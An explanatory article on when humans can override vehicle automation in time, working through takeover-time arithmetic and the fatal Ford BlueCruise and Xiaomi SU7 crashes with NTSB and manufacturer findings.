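# When a human can override automation in time: driving, piloting and spaceflight compared

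## The time an override needs and the time a failure allows

Automation can drive or fly cars, airliners and spacecraft for long stretches without a hand on the controls. In most of these vehicles a person still has to watch and step in when the automation goes wrong, an arrangement that can be called supervised automation. The form most people have used is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set distance behind the one in front. Engineers studied this arrangement well before the self-driving car. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) found such jobs in chemical and nuclear plants, in aircraft and ships, on urban railways and in the remote control of deep-ocean robots.

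An override is any action a person takes to stop, replace or correct what the automation is doing, such as tapping the brake to cancel cruise control. Whether it prevents irreversible harm depends largely on how quickly the failure would cause that harm and how long the person takes to understand what is happening and respond. It also depends on whether a safe option still exists by then.

### From the first sign to the point of no return

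In an invented example, a car is steering and braking for itself at 100 km/h on a motorway when a stationary lorry comes into view 150 m ahead, blocking the lane. The automation does not react, and traffic fills the lanes on both sides, so braking is the only way to avoid a collision. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs about 48 m to stop (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration).

If nobody does anything, the car hits the lorry after 5.4 seconds. After about 3.7 seconds, when the car is 48 m away, braking can no longer stop it short of the lorry. This is the point of no return, the moment after which no action by anyone can prevent the harm. The time available runs from the first detectable sign of the failure to the point of no return, so here it is about 3.7 seconds rather than 5.4. Braking later still reduces the impact speed, but if the brakes take effect half a second too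 late, the car hits the lorry at about 54 km/h.

A situation is recoverable if some available action can still lead to a safe state. This depends on the surroundings as much as on the machine. A skid that is recoverable in an empty car park may not be on a mountain road. If the next lane had been empty, the driver could have steered around the lorry, and the situation would probably have stayed recoverable for longer.

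Some machines can also give people more time to act by entering a fallback state, a condition in which the system can wait safely without prompt human action. A lift that loses power, for example, clamps its brakes and hangs between floors, where its passengers can wait an hour for a mechanic. A stopped car is usually in a fallback state too, though it is less safe if it has stopped in the fast lane at night. A spacecraft holding its distance from a space station can also be in one, but an airliner in flight cannot simply stop and wait.

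### Levels 2 and 3

The engineering standard for who should be watching the road in a car is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Levels 2 and 3 matter most for overrides. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within set conditions, including watching the road. The driver may look away but must respond to a takeover request, the system's signal to resume control. SAE International's *Automated driving*, an early summary of the levels, defined this signal as notice that the driver should "promptly" begin or resume driving.

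The joint edition of the standard, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), gives as an example of Level 3 a traffic-jam feature that drives by itself in dense motorway traffic and needs a human again when the traffic clears. If the system fails and the person does not respond, the car may do something like stop in its lane, but the person is meant to be the main safeguard. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces the standard's table of roles, makes the Level 3 user responsible for deciding whether and how to reach a "minimal risk condition", roughly a fallback state. At Level 4 the system reaches that condition without help.

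The levels describe the role a design expects of a person. SAE International says that a driver who neglects to monitor the road still has the role of driver, so a "Level 2" classification isn't evidence that the person responsible for watching the road is doing so.

The two levels also differ in when the driver's time to respond begins. At Level 2, the car may never issue a takeover request, and the driver may have to notice the failure by watching the road. At Level 3, the request starts a time budget, which is the part of the available time that the design gives the driver. In the lorry example, if an alarm sounds 1.5 seconds after the lorry comes into view, the budget is 2.2 of the 3.7 seconds available.

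Published budgets can overstate the time a driver has to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments, counted the budget up to the collision where there was an obstacle. At 100 km/h, with the brakes assumed above, a five-second budget counted this way leaves only about 3.3 seconds before the point of no return. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, allows for this by dividing the budget into the time the driver takes to resume control and a buffer for steadying the car and carrying out the manoeuvre.

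### What has to fit into the time

Zhang and colleagues divide a takeover into perceiving a signal, processing it, choosing a response, moving hands and feet back to the controls, and steering or braking. The same stages, slightly regrouped, apply to a pilot or an astronaut.

A person must first notice the problem, which can take almost no time or all the time available. A loud alarm shortens this step, while a silent failure, in which the automation stops working properly without warning, can greatly lengthen it. *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs* lists silent failures among the factors that significantly influence how long drivers need to take over.

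Understanding means working out what is wrong and what will happen next. Psychologists speak of situation awareness, which *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) describes as perceiving the relevant things, grasping what they mean and anticipating how they will develop. For example, a driver sees a parked car's front wheels turn outward, realises that the car may pull out and expects to brake.

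Deciding is quick when only one action makes sense, and slower when the person must choose between braking and steering. The person must then act, which can also take time. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving the arms from another task back to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the signal.

After that the machine has a lag of its own. Brake pressure has to build, a jet engine has to spool up, a radio command has to cross the distance to a spacecraft. A rescue is possible only if

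**noticing + understanding + deciding + acting + machine lag < time available**

The first four terms make up the response time, which is the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and begin the right action. Acting here means only starting the action, because the point of no return already includes the braking distance. If the brakes in the lorry example take 0.3 seconds to take effect, the driver has about 3.4 seconds for everything else.

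The "right" response in that definition is hard to measure. Some experiments measure the time until the driver's hands touch the wheel. Liang and colleagues reject this measure because hands return more or less by reflex, in about the same time whatever the scenario. They instead measure the time until the first conscious input, which researchers usually take to be a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal pressed beyond 10%. Even that doesn't show whether the driver's action was right. A number of the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found responses that were fast but hazardous, with violent braking or steering. Measured takeover times are therefore closer to a lower bound on the time a driver needs to respond correctly than to a measurement of that time.

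### Why the average driver is the wrong one to design for

Both sides of the inequality vary. People differ, and the same person is slower when tired or holding a phone. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times are typically right-skewed, with most drivers clustered at the quick end and a minority taking far longer than the average. Zhang and colleagues write that outliers, not the mean, determine the risk of collision. The means are also slightly too low, because experiments tend to leave out drivers who never reacted.

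A lognormal distribution is a convenient model for this shape. The logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve, so the times cannot fall below zero and the slow side has a long tail. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal fitted the spread of average times across experiments better than a bell curve did. This does not prove that individual drivers' times are lognormal, but both sets of times are skewed in the same direction.

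Suppose, for illustration, that response times are lognormal with a median of 3 seconds (close to the 2.7-second average across those experiments) and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The share of people who take longer than *t* seconds is 1 − Φ(ln(*t*/3)/0.5), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Time allowed | Share of people who need longer |
|---|---|
| 3 s | 50% |
| 4 s | 28% |
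| 6 s | 8% |
| 10 s | 0.8% |
| 14 s | 0.1% |

The mean of this distribution is 3.4 seconds, the same as the time available to the driver in the lorry example. If the system allowed only that long, about four drivers in ten would respond too late. Increasing the allowance from 3 seconds to 6 gives most of the late drivers enough time, and increasing it to 10 does the same for most of the rest. Even with 10 seconds, 0.8% of responses would be late, or 8,000 in a million takeover requests.

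The slow tail is also hard to detect in experiments. The lognormal and a bell curve with the same mean and spread both put about 8% of people beyond 6 seconds, but the bell curve puts roughly one-sixtieth as many beyond 10 seconds. Many takeover experiments have about 20 participants. Under the lognormal above, an experiment of that size has about a 15% chance of including anyone slower than 10 seconds, so it could hardly tell the two curves apart. A smooth curve fitted to alert volunteers also won't cover drivers who have fallen asleep, because they belong to a different population. For the same reasons, a single fixed figure for everybody, such as the few seconds that aircraft certification has assumed for pilots, gives little information about the slowest people.

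The time available also varies with speed, weather, visibility and what else is on the road. If it has a median of 10 seconds and the same spread as the response times, and is independent of them, the share of failures rises from 0.8% to 4.4%. The rise occurs because slow people now sometimes meet short emergencies, even though the typical emergency is no shorter than before. Assuming independence probably overstates the failures, since Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond faster when the situation is urgent. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times would bring the share back to 0.8%. This calculation doesn't cover whether the faster responses would be correct.

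### How an override fails

Sometimes the person supervising the automation is not watching. De Winter and colleagues recall one of the first fatal crashes of a partially automated car, which ran into the side of a truck after the driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to put his hands on the wheel. In such a crash, someone looking at the road may have ample time to act, but an inattentive driver uses up that time before noticing the danger. Good automation makes this worse in one respect, because a system that has worked on every previous trip gives its user little reason to keep checking.

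A person can also watch closely and still misunderstand what the machine is doing. A common form of this is the mode error, in which someone does what would be right if the machine were in a different state. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example, but it is dangerous for a driver to believe that the car is still steering itself when only the cruise control remains on. More time helps in these cases only if something corrects the misunderstanding during those extra seconds.

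Some failures leave too little time for any person to respond. Automatic emergency braking engages at the last possible moment, when a collision is, for example, less than 0.8 seconds away. Some military aircraft have so little natural stability that a computer must correct their flight continuously, and de Winter and colleagues note that these aircraft cannot fly if the computer fails. Training and louder alarms do not help in such cases, so either a machine must handle them or designers must prevent them.

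Finally, a person may act promptly and correctly but find that the control no longer has enough effect. If the road in the lorry example is icy and the car can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs nearly 390 m to stop. The lorry comes into view at 150 m, so even a driver with instant reflexes would hit it. Although the time available could be described as less than zero, this case needs a different remedy from failures that are too fast for any person, because a quicker computer would not have stopped the car in time either. Avoiding the collision would have required more grip, a lower speed or a longer view.

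### Trading and sharing control

So far the person and the automation have taken turns. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, called this trading control, where human and computer work on the same task at different times, like two friends who swap seats on a long drive. In sharing control they work on it at the same time, as when an instructor keeps one hand on the learner's steering wheel.

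Most supervised automation in cars trades control with the driver, so only one of them steers at a time. In the shared alternative that researchers have studied most closely, a motor gently pushes the steering wheel towards the path the automation would choose. The driver feels the push and can resist it without switching the system off. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink set out a debate over which approach is better, in which Abbink argues for sharing control and de Winter argues for trading it.

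Abbink argues that sharing control with the automation keeps the driver involved. In a simulator experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation's sensors failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who were sharing the steering stayed on the road, while all those who had handed it over went off. In terms of the rescue condition, sharing cuts the time needed to notice the failure, because the driver feels the guidance disappear, and most of the time needed to act, because the driver's hands are already on the wheel.

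De Winter replies that a complete sensor failure at the worst moment is rare, and that sharing control leads to more collisions in the emergencies where the automation was right. He bases this on a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues. If the automation steers correctly in 99% of 1,000 emergencies and into danger in the other 1%, he expects 10 collisions when it has sole control, 55 with strongly guided shared steering, and 228 with weakly guided shared steering. Shared steering still needs a valid input from the driver, so an unusually slow response is a risk in every emergency, whereas under trading it is a risk only when the automation fails.

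The answer depends on the 99% figure, which is de Winter's assumption. Both sides favour trading control in simple surroundings and sharing it in moderately complex ones. Abbink adds that trading becomes the best choice once the automation is reliable enough for the manufacturer to take responsibility for what it does, but that control should be shared as long as the driver is responsible and has to be ready to step in at any moment.

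## Ford BlueCruise: drivers who had time but were not watching

Ford's BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that steers, brakes and accelerates on approved motorways. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road. On two nights in early 2024, eight days apart, Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise drove at more than 70 mph into vehicles stopped in their lane. The two crashes killed three people, and neither the cars nor their drivers braked or swerved beforehand.

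The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but cannot make rules, reconstructed both crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It concluded that both drivers had an adequate opportunity to see the danger and begin to avoid it. The evidence is much stronger for the first crash than for the second.

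### San Antonio: nearly ten seconds to respond

The first crash happened at 9:48 p.m. on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The road was straight and lit, traffic was sparse, and a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane. The Ford approached at 74.7 mph (120 km/h). Its driver had a clear line of sight of 1,300 feet (about 400 m), which the car covered in about 12 seconds. At the 8 m/s² deceleration assumed in the lorry example, he could have avoided the collision by braking as late as about 2.1 seconds before impact. That gave him nearly ten seconds to respond, and perhaps slightly longer if he swerved into a free lane.

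The car tracks where the driver is looking with a camera-based monitoring system, which recorded much of what he did in that time. The table combines the system's data with the two times calculated above.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 | The system alerts the driver to look at the road |
| 12 | The Honda comes into the line of sight |
| 8 | The system alerts the driver again |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | He looks at the central screen |
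| 3.6 to 3.2 | He looks ahead |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | He looks at the screen |
| 2.1 | Braking can no longer prevent the collision |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | He looks ahead |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | He looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | He looks ahead |

An alert comes only after a driver has looked away for at least five seconds, so this driver had probably looked away just before the Honda came into view. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for one second in total, and only 0.4 seconds of that came while braking could still have prevented the crash.

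The danger was obvious for somewhat less than the full 12 seconds. According to the NTSB, the main sign that the Honda was stationary was looming, the growth of its image as the Ford came closer. At a steady speed, that image grows about 16 times as fast 3 seconds before impact as 12 seconds before. A driver who looked up early might have seen a car without realising that it had stopped. Shortly before the crash, though, another motorist travelling at 65 to 70 mph in a car without cruise control avoided the Honda with a quick lane change.

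The Ford driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He had been following on-screen directions to a charging station. Police found no sign that he was intoxicated, and he had driven the car nearly 12,000 miles since buying it new, so neither drink nor unfamiliarity explains his behaviour well. The NTSB attributed it to distraction and over-reliance, meaning that he depended on the automation without properly monitoring it. This is an inference, since he declined to be interviewed and people also look at navigation screens when they drive manually. But looking away for five seconds at a time is much harder when the driver also has to steer.

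### Philadelphia: three seconds at best

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford was travelling at about 71 mph when the Elantra should have come into view, and hit it at 72 mph. Both other drivers died.

The NTSB calculated that the sight line was at least 524 feet (160 m). A car at 71 mph covers 104 feet per second, so the driver had 524 ÷ 104, or about 5.0 seconds, before impact. At 45 mph, which is 66 feet per second, she would have had 524 ÷ 66, or about 7.9 seconds. A slower car also stops in a shorter distance, which increases the benefit:

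**time available = sight distance ÷ speed − speed ÷ (2 × deceleration)**

The last term is the time the car would take to cover its braking distance without slowing. With a deceleration of 8 m/s², the time available is about 3 seconds at 71 mph and 6.7 seconds at 45 mph. Driving 58% above the limit therefore cut the available time by more than half. In the illustrative distribution of response times used earlier, about half of drivers need longer than 3 seconds, but only 5% or 6% need longer than 6.7 seconds.

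Even the 3 seconds may be an overestimate. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford may have hidden the stopped cars until it swerved around them. Investigators could not tell when the cars had become visible, because the Ford's main recorder kept only the last two seconds before impact, and by then the Genesis was already in the next lane. The NTSB says that an attentive driver travelling at the posted limit would likely have had enough time, but this does not establish that there was enough time at 71 mph.

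The driver was also drunk. The NTSB used a hospital test from about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, around twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Cannabis may have added to her impairment. A photograph from the monitoring camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. Because alcohol, a phone and excessive speed were all involved, we can learn much less from this crash than from the first about how automation affects a sober driver's attention. The NTSB lists over-reliance as one of several factors that may have interacted.

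Alcohol may also have contributed to the San Antonio crash. The Honda's driver, who was killed, probably had a blood alcohol level above 0.3 g/dL, which could explain why he had stopped in a motorway lane.

### Why the cars did not brake

BlueCruise controls its speed through adaptive cruise control. Ford designed this system so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. The company was worried that the system would misidentify a sign or a bridge as a stationary car and brake suddenly, endangering traffic behind. Both Fords were travelling faster than 65 mph. The owner's manual has a general warning that cruise control does not avoid crashes, but it does not mention this rule, so even a driver who had studied the manual would not have known about it.

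Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was the remaining safeguard and was switched on in both cars. On the Mach-E it brakes only when combined radar and camera data reach the highest confidence level on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia the system first registered the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, at a confidence of 0, and the camera never identified a threat. Full braking from first detection would have reduced the impact speed by only about 7 mph. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, far too late for a driver to respond. In San Antonio the recorder meant to store the equivalent data failed to save it.

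Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to react to a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The Mach-E had done well in safety ratings, but those ratings gave little evidence about its performance at 70 mph, because the tests of emergency braking behind a stopped car went up to only 25 mph in the US and about 50 mph in Europe.

A new US standard, FMVSS 127, will require more of emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in May 2024, and as of March 2026 the deadline for most new cars to comply was September 2029. Emergency braking must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph it must activate, but the standard sets no minimum speed reduction.

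Under these rules, a car travelling at 45 mph in Philadelphia would have had to stop in time. For San Antonio, the NTSB estimated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the Honda at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. The estimated chance of serious or fatal injury would fall from 76% to under 1%. The standard does not guarantee this result, because a system that braked much later would also comply.

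### A timer that a glance resets

BlueCruise's monitoring system warns a driver who has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent, and eventually the car slows to 10 km/h or stops. A forward glance of 0.2 seconds resets the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. At the San Antonio car's speed, the car would travel about 160 m during each of those 4.8-second gaps. The reset also cancels the slowdown, BlueCruise's closest equivalent to a fallback state for an inattentive driver.

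In San Antonio, the system classified the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash, with medium to high confidence. It did the same in Philadelphia with high confidence, because the driver's eyes pointed forwards. Investigators later put a test driver in the same position in another Mach-E and had him look at a phone held above the steering wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the windscreen. Its camera sits on the steering column and faces the driver, so it cannot detect an object between the wheel and the windscreen that blocks the driver's view.

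A glance of 0.2 seconds is far too short for a driver to recover awareness of the road. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which people drove manually while occasionally looking at a display inside the car. Sometimes a hazard appeared just after they looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked at the display for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond, and none of them crashed. Those who had looked at it for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds and crashed more often.

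The San Antonio driver's glances at the screen lasted 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, and he never looked ahead for more than 0.4 seconds in between. Even responding as fast as the quicker group in the experiment would have taken him several times that long. The comparison is rough, since the experiment used sudden hazards and manual driving, but he would probably have been slower than its participants because they were already steering and he had left that to the car.

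People also miss hazards they do not expect. In laboratory tests that the NTSB describes, when half of the scenes contained a hazard, younger viewers needed about 0.25 seconds of road footage to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, and older viewers needed about 0.45 seconds. Viewers given a brief look missed 57% of the hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one, which is still more often than drivers meet a stopped car on an open motorway.

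Euro NCAP, the European safety rating programme, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings. A car must warn the driver after 3 seconds of looking away, and also after a total of 10 seconds within any 30. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have reached the 10-second limit unless he had looked at the road for two seconds in between. Under the 3-second rule, his last alert would have come at least two seconds earlier. That might not have saved anyone, because he was looking at the screen again three seconds after the alert he did get.

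### Why people stop watching reliable machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then ask those same people to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happened. People also lose skill through lack of practice, but need more skill than usual when they have to take over because something has gone wrong.

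Both drivers in the BlueCruise crashes seem to have turned their attention to something else, as if they had judged, perhaps unconsciously, that the car did not need watching. Fading vigilance, in which the mind wanders while watching a dull scene, does not explain the crashes very well on its own. The San Antonio driver crashed in the 26th minute after starting the car, and the Philadelphia driver had been in hands-free mode for less than a minute and a half.

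Drivers' experience encourages that judgement. Ford figures that Jacobs gives in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* show that drivers had filed roughly 2,000 reports about BlueCruise since 2021. About three dozen of these involved crashes, nine of them in hands-free mode. Ford claimed half a billion miles for the system, which works out to one reported hands-free crash per 55 million miles. The count is surely incomplete, but even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, someone who drove 10,000 hands-free miles a year would have such a crash about once in 55 years.

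In a 2001 study, air traffic controllers were also worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they monitored passively than when they controlled the traffic themselves. The difference was larger in heavy traffic. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy cited the study in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles*.

In a study of everyday driving by Mueller and colleagues (2025), drivers using Level 2 systems that require hands on the wheel got a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared generations of systems from the same manufacturer and found that drivers engaged in considerably more non-driving activity when the newer system could steer for longer without a break. The NTSB cites both studies. The second is especially awkward for designers because it suggests that improving the automation can make drivers worse at supervising it.

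A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined how drivers learn the safeguards. As Homendy describes the results, drivers learned the sequence of warnings and found gaps in it when they could do other things. In a separate IIHS survey, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer.

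Watching the road is not always enough either. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who see a hazard ahead but expect the automation to deal with it, a mistake that an eye-tracking camera could not detect.

The overall harm from over-reliance is harder to estimate. The IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane departure warnings. The Level 2 cars did not have lower crash rates. Drivers' inattention may have cancelled out the automation's benefit, or the automation may have made little difference either way. The models dated from 2013 to 2019, before BlueCruise existed.

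One remedy, which Abbink recommends, is for the driver and the car to share the steering. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that drivers stayed more engaged when they could easily override the steering, although the car then stayed less precisely in the middle of its lane. This works only if people keep their hands on the wheel, which hands-free driving does not require. Homendy takes a simpler approach in her own Subaru, using adaptive cruise control but leaving lane-centring off because she knows she would get distracted.

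### Ford's reply and the recommendations

Ford's main defence is that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", as a spokesperson told CNN (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). This is a fair summary of the findings, but it does not answer the criticism, because the 65 mph rule and the 0.2-second reset were deliberate design choices. Ford also says that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, but whether they do is disputed.

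Ford had evidence of driver inattention before it launched BlueCruise. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential documents from 2018 and 2019 showing that some test drivers stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings. In one Ford trial of a rival system, General Motors' Super Cruise, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, according to Jacobs. Ford says that it then improved the displays and alerts, and that neither customer feedback nor its own research since the launch has shown that drivers are confused. The driver in San Antonio seems to have understood the system well enough, so confusion was probably not the problem there.

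BlueCruise was a reasonably careful design by the standards of its industry. The NTSB praised Ford for limiting hands-free driving to approved roads and for using a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Some earlier systems only measured force on the steering wheel. In a fatal 2016 Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, the automation was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

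In six new recommendations, the NTSB asked Ford to detect repeated short distractions and phones held in the line of sight, to let BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is switched on, and to limit speeding more tightly. Ford's speed-limiting feature was optional and let drivers set a cruising speed up to 20 mph above the limit, so it would have allowed 65 mph in the Philadelphia work zone. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring, crash recording and automatic crash reports to manufacturers in all new Level 2 cars. It also asked the Department of Transportation for design guidelines, including maximum speeds that match what the safety systems can handle.

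Ford promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration", which does not commit it to any specific action. It is unclear whether Ford has since accepted them. Meanwhile, drivers have used the system far more. They passed a billion hands-free miles about five years after its 2021 launch, Dnistran reports in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*.

The NTSB asked for standard crash data from automated cars in 2017, but NHTSA dropped a planned rule on the subject in 2025. Congress also required a rule by November 2024 to put technology against impaired driving in all new cars. Such technology might have kept the Philadelphia driver off the road. NHTSA missed the deadline, and in its latest published plan it expected only to finish analysing public comments by November 2026.

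### Inquiries into BlueCruise and Tesla

NHTSA opened its own investigation of BlueCruise after the two crashes, and it was still under way in February 2026. The Wall Street Journal reports that the agency had received more than 2,000 complaints about the system. Some describe problems other than inattention. A Ford engineer told the company that she and her husband were using BlueCruise near Toledo, Ohio, when he tapped the brakes for an exit and their pickup accelerated into a guardrail. If that account is right, he tried to override the automation and failed.

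At that time NHTSA was also investigating Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which needs a supervising driver despite its name. The NTSB had already examined four crashes that happened between 2016 and 2019 in Teslas using partial automation, beginning with the one in Williston, and found that the driver had relied too much on the automation in each.

Official crash counts cannot be used to compare how well each company's drivers supervise, because the companies differ in how they learn of crashes. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, about 85% of the national total, while Ford had reported 35. But Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data its cars transmit automatically, whereas the data Ford's cars transmitted did not include whether an airbag had gone off. Ford found out about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on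 an internet forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

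## How much warning a driver needs: the Xiaomi SU7 crash and the ten-second rule

On the night of 29 March 2025, near Tongling in eastern China, a driver took control of her car about a second after its automation warned of an obstacle. She still hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and the crash killed her and her two passengers. Unlike the Ford drivers, who had not been watching the road and never braked, she responded quickly, so the length of the warning matters much more in her case.

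The car was an SU7, the first electric car from the phone maker Xiaomi. It was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), which KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* describes as managing speed, lane changes and motorway ramps. NOA is a Level 2 system, so the driver had to watch the road throughout.

### Two to four seconds

Roadworks had diverted traffic onto the opposite side of the motorway, with barriers in place. Xiaomi published a summary of the car's log three days after the crash. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces the summary, with times given to the second.

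| Clock time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA is switched on, at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Alert to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning; the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes control, steering 22° left with the brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Steering 1° right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier |
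| 22:44:28 | The automatic emergency call system triggers |

The car therefore hit the barrier about two to four seconds after the warning. If it slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h, it averaged 29.6 m/s, so it was roughly 60 to 120 m from the barrier when the warning came.

A driver who brakes fully one second after the warning travels 32 m before braking and another 65 m while stopping, assuming the same 8 m/s² deceleration as in the lorry example. The total of 97 m falls inside the range, so small differences in timing determine whether braking could have prevented the crash.

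| Time from warning to impact | Distance at the warning | Time before braking could no longer stop the car | Result of full braking after 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 59 m | None (0.2 s too late) | Impact at 89 km/h |
| 3 s | 89 m | 0.7 s | Impact at 42 km/h |
| 4 s | 118 m | 1.7 s | Stops 21 m short |

In the first row, the warning came too late for braking to prevent the crash. Full braking at the instant of the warning would have cut the impact speed to about 34 km/h, but with a one-second delay the car would have hit at 89 km/h. In the last row, a driver as quick as this one could have stopped in time. The average driver in takeover experiments takes about 2.7 seconds to respond, so they would have needed about 152 m to stop and would have crashed in all three cases.

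These figures leave out any braking by the car before the driver took over. The log records that NOA had started to slow the car, but not how hard. If it braked at 3 m/s² for that first second, the distance needed to stop falls from 97 m to 84 m, which would be just short enough to avoid the crash in the three-second case.

The driver does not seem to have braked at full strength. The car slowed by only 19 km/h between the warning and the impact, which full braking would do in about 0.7 seconds. The pedal readings of 31% and 38% also suggest partial braking, although pedal travel is only a rough guide to braking force. She may have been trying to steer around the barrier instead. The summary does not include the car's position in its lane or the space on either side, so it isn't enough to judge whether steering could have worked.

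### What the log leaves open

The log omits fractions of a second, which widens the range further. A warning stamped 22:44:24 could have come at the start or the end of that second, and the same is true of the impact, so the interval could be anything from just over one second to just under five. The log is consistent with both TechNode's figure of no more than three seconds and KrASIA's account, which puts the impact three seconds after the driver took over, or about four after the warning.

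The driver may also have had time to react before the warning, because a person may notice roadworks or a barrier before the car's sensors do. Xiaomi did not publish when the barrier came into view, and it is unclear whether the driver was watching. The alert to hold the wheel came more than seven and a half minutes before the obstacle warning, and the summary does not show how long her hands had been off the wheel.

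All of this evidence comes from the manufacturer. According to RTHK's *Xiaomi hands over data in fatal SU7 crash in Anhui* (2025), Xiaomi posted a summary of data it had given to the police, in a statement that did not mention the fire after the collision. The car's owner was not in the car, but his fiancée was among the dead. Zhu reports that he told the Chinese news site The Paper he doubted the company's account, though he confirmed that Xiaomi had contacted him when it said it had.

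Tongling set up a special investigation team, as Shen reported soon after the crash, but the team does not appear to have published any findings. The public in China usually can't see accident reports, according to *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, a Hindustan Times article about another SU7 crash. So there is no independent reconstruction like the NTSB's to settle the timing.

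It is clearer why emergency braking did not prevent the crash. Xiaomi said the system could brake for a stationary vehicle at night at up to 120 km/h, and the car was within that limit. But TechNode reports that the system did not respond to traffic cones, barriers or guardrails, apparently because doing so could cause false braking. Ford had made a similar trade-off for stationary vehicles when its cars were travelling above 65 mph. The standard SU7 also had no lidar, a laser sensor that can measure the shape of distant objects in the dark better than cameras and radar can. Lidar might have detected the barrier earlier, but the car would still have needed software that braked for barriers.

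### China's new rules for Level 2

China had mostly relied on recommended standards for Level 2 systems. In July 2026 its industry ministry announced a mandatory one, GB 47955-2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will affect most buyers. Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars in 2026 have Level 2 systems, and over 30% of models have navigation-assisted ones like NOA.

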